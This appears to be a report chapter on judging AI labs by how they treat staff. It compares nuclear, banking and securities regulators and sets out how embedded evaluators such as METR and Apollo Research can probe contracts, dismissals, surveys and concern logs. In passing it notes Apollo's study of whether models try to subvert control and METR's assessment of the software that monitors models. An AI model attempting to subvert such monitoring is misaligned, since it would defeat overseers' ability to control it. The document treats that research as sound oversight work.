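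Finding risky patterns at most institutions doesn't show that the method can predict which ones will get into trouble. Suppose examiners find such patterns at 80% of the banks that later have a serious failure and 60% of those that don't. If a bank had a 10% chance of such a failure before the examination, finding the patterns there would raise it to only 13%. DNB's accounts of its work don't compare banks in this way, and they can't show what would otherwise have happened at a bank that changed after an examination. An examination's detailed findings may still help a board fix a particular weakness.

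Supervisors also disagree about what they are examining. In its *Supervisors on Supervision* project, Starling Insights found that they had no agreed definition of culture and that some feared making moral judgements about the firms they oversee. The project quotes Steven Maijoor, DNB's chair of supervision, who is wary of focusing too much on culture because "this is about behaviors". Focusing on behaviour makes findings easier to check, since two examiners are more likely to agree that a director interrupted a colleague than that a bank has an arrogant culture.

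### Bullying as a breach of financial rules

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how people in finance treat their colleagues. In *Non-financial misconduct in financial services*, it argues that serious bullying, harassment and violence can harm firms and confidence in financial services if firms let them go unchecked. Its leaders have also linked a healthy workplace to good governance and consumer protection, according to Doyle Clayton's *Non-financial misconduct from policy to practice*. One plausible reason is that a trader who fears their manager may not report the manager for misleading customers.

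Since 1 September 2026, the FCA's conduct rules have explicitly covered such behaviour at about 37,000 regulated non-bank firms, according to VinciWorks' *FCA non-financial misconduct rules are now in force* (2026). Banks already had similar rules. Mondaq's *Understanding the new non-financial misconduct rule* explains that the misconduct must be serious and relate to the person's role at work, but need not involve financial services. A manager who repeatedly humiliates an assistant could break the rule even if clients get good advice. The firm has to assess the conduct, which can also count against the manager's fitness to work in a regulated role.

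Linklaters' *FCA finalises non-financial misconduct guidance* reports that 95% of the 79 respondents to a consultation wanted the FCA's guidance. This shows demand for clear rules but doesn't show that bullying predicts harm to customers. Herrington Carmichael's *The new FCA rules for tackling non-financial misconduct in financial services* acknowledges the objection that personnel departments, employment tribunals and the police already deal with such behaviour. The extended rules have been in force for three months, which is too short a time to know whether they uncover other misconduct or mainly add paperwork.

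### Penalising a clause that blocked nobody

The SEC, the US securities regulator, can penalise a company for the wording of a contract. Rule 21F-17, in force since August 2011, forbids anyone to "take any action to impede" a person from telling the SEC about a possible breach of securities law. Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC* (2015) explains that this includes enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement against such a person. In 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements, asking it to apply rules of this kind.

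The SEC brought its first case over restrictive wording against KBR, an engineering company that had made witnesses in internal investigations agree not to discuss their interviews without permission (SEC, 2015). The SEC fined KBR even though it was "unaware of any instances" in which the wording had stopped an employee from reporting to it, according to Ropes & Gray's *SEC Imposes Fine on KBR for Violating Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2015). Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from the SEC's Latest Enforcement Sweep* explains that the SEC has since brought similar cases over standard separation agreements, including some where it had no evidence that the company had enforced them.

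Acting on a contract's wording alone makes sense because a regulator rarely hears about a report that a contract prevented. If the SEC had to find a silenced witness first, the companies with the most effective gag clauses would be the least likely to be caught. Checking a contract also takes little effort and requires less subjective judgement than assessing a company's culture.

But a forbidden clause is weak evidence of any other offence. KBR broke the rule by using the wording, whether or not anyone there had committed fraud. The rule protects only communication with the SEC about securities law. It would not directly protect an AI researcher who told a journalist about a shortened safety test. A report to the SEC would qualify only if it concerned a possible securities violation, such as misleading investors about the test.

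### When bad treatment settles the matter

Of the four regulators, only the NRC and DNB use staff treatment mainly to decide where to look more closely. Bullying a colleague can justify a penalty by itself under the FCA's rules, as can using a forbidden clause under the SEC's. None of the four considers mistreatment of staff enough to prove that a reactor is dangerous or a company's accounts are false.

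Good treatment isn't conclusive evidence either. At one plant, NRC inspectors found that staff were willing to raise nuclear safety concerns and felt able to stop work, but also found weaknesses in leadership and in how people treated one another.

How much evidence a regulator needs depends on what it plans to do. If one complaint in five points to a real hazard, the NRC can reasonably spend 80 hours investigating each one, or about 400 hours for every hazard found. At that rate, closing a plant because of a single complaint would be a mistake four times out of five.

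## How outside evaluators can examine and weigh a lab's treatment of staff

An NRC inspector can pick nuclear workers at random and question them. Evaluators of AI labs have no such power and meet only the staff the lab lets them meet. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced terms for outsiders who work on their premises. Those terms largely determine what anyone could learn about how the two companies treat staff.

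### Who evaluators may talk to

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", partly to verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR had begun this work (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and about the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian article about the announcement. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the METR staff as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

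Altman had made a similar promise for OpenAI, but the company's agreements give outsiders less. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research (which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers), the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's assessors can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Assessors can ask to speak to more people. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.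 OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

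That rule is defensible for questions about models, because an engineer may misremember a test result and OpenAI's records can correct the mistake. It works badly for questions about staff. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that colleagues have stopped reporting problems because they are afraid. OpenAI probably has no record of that, so Apollo would have to ask the company to confirm that its own employees fear it. If OpenAI had not approved the engineer in advance, the company would also know about the conversation before it properly began. Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him over his communications with METR, so an engineer might well decide not to speak to Apollo.

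| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share as they would with colleagues | Approved staff, and others only with OpenAI's knowledge | Transluce's published terms don't mention interviews |
| What the lab can redact | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
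| What the evaluator can say about limits | Whether it thinks the redactions were justified | How redactions and refusals to confirm affect its conclusions | Which access OpenAI refused, and whether redactions mattered |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Whether models try to subvert control | OpenAI's own alignment tests |

None of the published terms lists the treatment of staff as a subject. Anthropic's terms come closest, because "practices" could include how the company handles an employee who reports a breach of its safety framework. OpenAI's first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards. METR will also assess "monitoring" at OpenAI, which refers to the software that watches AI models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions, all about models.

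Yet Apollo Research's own *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives a good reason to look further. It argues that a company's practices, such as how it responds when a model behaves worryingly, often affect the risk as much as the model does. Apollo will already examine whether models attempted subversion during internal use, so without a new agreement it could also ask who first noticed each suspicious case, whom they told, and what happened next. The answers would show how OpenAI treats staff who notice a possible problem, which is when its treatment of them matters most for safety.

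#### Are the evaluators independent?

Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic, because it is too small, has too many personal ties to the company and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. These connections would be a serious problem in financial auditing, but they are partly an advantage for learning about staff treatment, since people confide in friends. However, an evaluator can't easily publish a friend's story without exposing the friend, and may find it awkward to criticise the managers of people it sees every day.

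Money is less of a concern. METR takes no payment from Anthropic for this work and no donations from AI companies or their staff, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news article. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI either, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve the people Transluce sends.

METR has also contradicted its host in public, which suggests that it was not merely being polite. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

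Gyges is right about authority, though, because both labs invited their evaluators in and could ask them to leave. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that OpenAI's dismissals expose the risks of self-policing. An evaluator who depends on an invitation may hesitate to ask about a disputed dismissal, because the subject is more embarrassing to the lab than a benchmark score.

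### What labs remove before publication

Anthropic redacted much more than "narrow categories" suggests. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measures how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from it, and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. This right may have been broader because METR's work began in August, before Anthropic announced its terms. METR was free to say that the evidence had been removed, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

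An outside review can be published without heavy redaction. Earlier in the year, METR examined risks from AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

In November a committee of British MPs asked Anthropic for the unredacted report on its research. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused on 4 December because the redacted material could help other developers move faster. White accepted that the refusal makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, asked the same day for a confidential copy by 11 December.

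Anthropic's argument about rivals hardly applies to staff treatment. A rival could not train a better model by reading a lab's exit contract or learning that the lab investigated 31 of 40 internal complaints. Employees' privacy is a better reason for redaction, and evaluators can protect it by removing names and publishing the counts.

Evaluators should pay particular attention to the exemption for legal communications. Anthropic's preset categories of exempt material include communications between the company and its lawyers, who usually handle disputed dismissals. A lab that runs every internal investigation through its legal department could therefore withhold most of the evidence about retaliation without redacting anything improperly. Before starting, an evaluator should ask for a dated summary of each case, written by someone other than the lawyers.

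### Why staff hold back

Employees may keep quiet in front of an evaluator even if the lab has told them to speak freely. Korbak and two co-authors write that the way OpenAI handled their dismissals has made former colleagues afraid to work as they used to, and that if conduct that was normal last month can get someone fired, everyone has to guess what is allowed. The three have an obvious interest in making this claim, and no survey has tested it. But it is plausible, because someone who can't tell which conversations are risky will avoid more of them than the company meant to forbid.

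Small teams add to the problem, because a manager can often guess who talked. An employee who writes to METR on a company laptop may assume that the security team can read the message. Some employees also hold back out of loyalty to colleagues. IT之家 reports that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives employees who own shares a reason to describe the company favorably.

A small number of interviews can miss retaliation. METR held about fifteen with Anthropic staff over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), though these concerned the pace of research. Suppose an evaluator interviews fifteen randomly chosen employees about retaliation, and one employee in ten has seen it. The chance of interviewing at least one of those who have is about 79%. If only a third of them would tell an evaluator,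 the chance of hearing about any retaliation drops to about 40%, so an evaluator who heard of none would have learned very little.

### How anonymous surveys help

A survey can reach everyone, and an employee who fills in the same form as 800 colleagues attracts no attention. The evaluator should run the survey outside the company's systems and include contractors and people who left recently, since the most frightened or angry staff may already have gone.

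Staff surveys by labs have had basic flaws. METR (2026) reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used as evidence that its models couldn't yet automate research. METR objected to the sample size, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The survey had these problems even though staff had little reason to be afraid of answering questions about the use of models.

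Missing answers matter much more in a survey about fear, because frightened staff may not reply. Suppose a lab has 100 safety staff, 60 of them reply, and 48 of those say they can raise concerns safely. The lab can announce a score of 80%, above the 70% that the Future of Life Institute describes as best practice. But if the 40 who didn't reply were all too afraid to, the true figure is 48%. If they all felt safe but were too busy to reply, it is 88%. An evaluator should publish the whole range, from 48% to 88%.

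Some employees won't trust a promise of anonymity. In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed randomised response, a method that protects people even from whoever runs the survey. In one simple version, the survey asks, "Have you kept a safety concern to yourself this year?" Each employee privately tosses a coin, then answers yes if it lands heads and answers honestly if it lands tails. A yes doesn't show that an employee kept a concern quiet, because the coin may have landed heads.

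The evaluator can still estimate the overall share. If 120 of 200 employees answer yes, about 100 of them did so because of the coin. That leaves 20 yes answers among the roughly 100 employees who answered honestly, or 20%. This estimate is less precise, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, compared with about 6 if everyone had answered a direct question truthfully, so the method works better for a whole lab than for a team of a dozen.

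Free-text answers are the most informative part of a survey and the least anonymous. A lab holds years of its employees' messages, and could use a language model to try to identify who wrote an anonymous comment by comparing its style with those messages. Evaluators should paraphrase comments before anyone at the lab sees them, and should not report separate results for very small teams.

A survey can show that staff are afraid to speak up, but to find out whether their fear is justified, an evaluator has to look at what happened to people who spoke up.

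### What the law already requires

Before giving a lab credit for protecting its staff, an evaluator should check whether the law required it to. California's SB 53 forbids advanced AI developers from using contracts or policies to stop employees who assess or manage the most serious risks from reporting a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or someone in the company with the power to act. That part of the law doesn't cover contractors, most engineers or anyone who goes to a journalist.

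European protection is broader in most respects. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has extended the 2019 whistleblowing directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors, former staff and job applicants, and no contract can waive it. If someone suffers after making a report, the employer must prove it acted for another reason. The directive also protects people who go public in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have not acted on an earlier report. But the report must concern a breach of the law, and the person must have reasonable grounds to believe it is true. Google DeepMind's London staff depend on British law instead.

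The United States has no federal law specifically for AI whistleblowers. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors who tell regulators, Congress or their managers about a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if the company has broken no law. That would help with the most common gap in the other two, since cutting a safety test short is often lawful. The bill would also stop employers from making staff sign these rights away. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its session ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

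A practice that the law compels tells an outsider less about the lab that follows it. Suppose, with invented figures, that before SB 53 60% of careful labs and 20% of careless ones had an anonymous reporting channel. Having one was then three times as probable at a careful lab. If the law raises those figures to 100% and 95%, the ratio drops to about 1.05, and the channel is almost worthless as evidence. (Its absence becomes a much clearer warning, because the lab is now breaking the law.)

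Practices that go beyond a lab's legal duties remain informative. For example, a lab might extend SB 53's protections to its contractors, or give its California staff the rights that its Dublin staff already have. An evaluator should also record when the lab adopted each practice, because a lab that set up a reporting channel before the law required one did so voluntarily.

### Six things to examine

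Most of the evidence about staff treatment has an innocent explanation. A lab that knows how outsiders will score it can also improve its score without treating its staff any better.

| Indicator | How to verify it | Innocent explanation | How a lab can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract texts | Collect signed copies from current and former staff in several countries, and compare them with the official template | A law firm's old template | Show the new template while old contracts stay in force, or move the clause into the share documents |
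| Enforcement history | Ask for every legal threat, arbitration and cancelled payment, then ask former staff the same question | Someone really did steal secrets | Make threats by phone, or settle on secret terms |
| What happened to each logged concern | Pick cases at random from the full log and trace each one to a decision and a repair | The concern was mistaken | Log only the easy concerns, or close cases without fixing anything |
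| Careers of those who raised concerns | Compare their pay, promotions and departures with those of similar colleagues | Their work was already poor | Give them dull work on the same pay, or promote one famous critic |
| Exit rates of safety staff | Rebuild the team's membership from dated records, and interview the people who left | Better offers, or the end of a project | Move people to other teams first, or use share grants to delay departures |
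| Purpose and limits of monitoring | Read the rules and a sample of actual searches, with the reason recorded for each | Protecting the model weights | Call a search for critics a security investigation |

Journalists and other outsiders without access can investigate the contracts and some of the enforcement, and can use public career profiles to estimate how many safety staff have left. Evaluators need the lab's records to assess the other three indicators.

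The log of concerns is the most valuable of the six because it connects a warning with what the lab did about the hazard. But managers decide what goes into it. An evaluator can estimate how many concerns are missing with a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose the log contains 60 concerns, and independent interviews with staff turn up 20, of which 12 are in the log. The log then seems to capture about 60% of concerns, so there are about 100 in total and 40 are missing from the log. The true number missing is probably higher, because staff who were willing to use the log will also be more willing to talk to an evaluator.

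Careers are harder to interpret because labs are small and careers differ for many reasons. If 8 of 20 researchers who raised no concerns are promoted over two years, but only 3 of 20 similar researchers who did raise concerns are, the gap suggests retaliation. But even if raising a concern made no difference, a gap at least that wide against those who spoke up would arise about 8% of the time. The comparison is enough to justify reading their performance reviews, particularly any that changed tone soon after the concern, but not enough to accuse the lab of retaliation.

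Exit rates have the same problem. If a tenth of a company's staff leave each year, a safety team of 20 would lose four or more people in a year about 13% of the time by chance alone. The reasons people give for leaving are more useful than the rate, provided they can speak freely.

An evaluator examining how a lab monitors its staff should start with the searches that the lab would find hardest to justify, such as a search for everyone who has written to METR, a regulator or an employment lawyer. A lab can easily justify recording who downloaded model weights.

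### Combining the evidence

After gathering signals, an evaluator decides how far each one should change a forecast. The evaluator converts the forecast probability into odds, so 40% becomes 2 to 3, and multiplies them by the signal's likelihood ratio. This gives the new odds, which convert back into a probability.

The figures in this example are invented. An evaluator thinks there is a 40% chance that a lab will break a safety commitment in the coming year. The evaluator then learns that the lab is defending a lifelong gag clause, which the evaluator considers twice as likely at a lab that will break a commitment as at one that won't. This doubles the odds of a broken commitment from 2:3 to 4:3, which raises the forecast to 57%.

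Several safety researchers then resign. The evaluator considers this three times as likely at a lab that will break a commitment as at one that won't. If the resignations are independent of the clause, the odds become 12 to 3 and the forecast rises to 80%.

But the researchers may have resigned because of the clause. A careful lab that foolishly defended such a clause would lose people too, so the resignations are weaker evidence than they seem. The evaluator should estimate how much more probable the resignations are at a bad lab than at a careful one, given that both are defending a gag clause. If they are 1.5 times as probable rather than 3 times, the forecast is 67%.

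Counting labs makes the difference easier to see. Imagine 1,000 labs, of which 400 will break a commitment.

| | Will break a commitment | Won't | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labs | 400 | 600 | 40% |
| Labs that defend a gag clause | 240 | 180 | 57% |
| Those that also lose safety staff, if the signals are independent | 144 | 36 | 80% |
| Those that also lose safety staff, if the signals overlap | 144 | 72 | 67% |

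Evidence about staff treatment usually overlaps. One dispute can produce a dismissal, an open letter, three resignations and a dozen articles, and an evaluator who multiplies in a separate likelihood ratio for each will soon be 99% certain because of a single event. It is safer to group everything that follows from one dispute and give the group one ratio.

Nobody has measured these ratios for AI labs, so evaluators have to choose them by judgement and should keep them modest. The NRC's data on "human performance" tags offer a rough benchmark. A high count raised the chance that a plant would move to closer oversight from about 20% to 42%, a likelihood ratio of about 2.9. Those tags came from trained inspectors who had examined faults on site, so a newspaper report of an unhappy employee probably deserves a lower ratio. Evaluators should also give a range. For example, a ratio between 1.2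 and 3 would raise the 40% forecast to between 44% and 67%.

### How much silence is worth

The same method shows why a lab deserves little credit for having no public complaints if its staff can't complain. Suppose, again with invented figures, that at labs where staff can speak freely, there are no complaints in 30% of the cases where the lab goes on to break a commitment and in 90% of the cases where it doesn't. An absence of complaints is then three times as likely when the lab will keep its commitment, and it lowers the forecast probability of a broken commitment from 40% to 18%.

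Suppose a second lab gags its staff so effectively that complaints are absent in 90% of the bad cases and 95% of the good ones. Hearing no complaints then lowers the forecast only to 39%. The evaluator should be twice as worried about this lab as about the first, even though neither lab's staff complained.

That is a very strong gag. The American studies of NDAs suggested that ordinary clauses suppress about one complaint in five. If gags had that effect at both kinds of lab, silence would still lower the forecast to about 24%. An evaluator therefore needs to know how strong the gag is as well as whether one exists, because a clause that threatens millions of dollars in shares is likely to suppress more complaints than a forgotten sentence in a template.

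Often the evaluator won't know whether staff are gagged. If a strong gag and no gag seem equally likely, silence lowers the forecast to about 30%. An anonymous survey can recover some of the information that a gag hides. Suppose a strongly gagged lab allows a survey that would find no serious complaints at 50% of bad labs and 90% of good ones. A clean result would lower the forecast for that lab from 39% to 26%. A lab with a good record should want the survey, so refusing to allow it is a mild warning sign.

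### A rule for using the evidence

Evaluators should let a lab's treatment of staff prompt a closer inspection whenever the burden of inspecting is small compared with the harm it might reveal. A lifelong gag clause, a disputed dismissal of someone who dealt with outside assessors, a sudden run of departures from a safety team or an empty log of concerns is reason enough to ask for records and interview more people, even without proof of retaliation. The evaluator should concentrate on the work those people did. For example, if the person who tested a model's safeguards has left on bad terms, the evaluator should ask to repeat the tests.

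An evaluator should lower a lab's rating only for facts it can establish. Examples are a legal threat against a former employee over safety criticism, a finding of retaliation by a court or regulator, a logged warning about a serious hazard that managers left unfixed without a good reason, and continued enforcement of a gag clause after outsiders have pointed it out. The evaluator should keep an allegation on file, marked as an allegation, until better evidence arrives. It should count each event once, under either staff treatment or safety conduct, and choose which before seeing how the choice affects the ranking.

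Evaluators should never let good treatment of staff make up for missing technical evidence. If a lab hasn't shown that its safeguards withstand attack, or won't let anyone check its test environments, an evaluator should record that part of its safety as unknown, even if its whistleblowing policy is generous and its researchers are content. If a lab publishes no test results and has no public critics, evaluators lack both kinds of evidence and shouldn't treat the absence of criticism as a substitute for the results.
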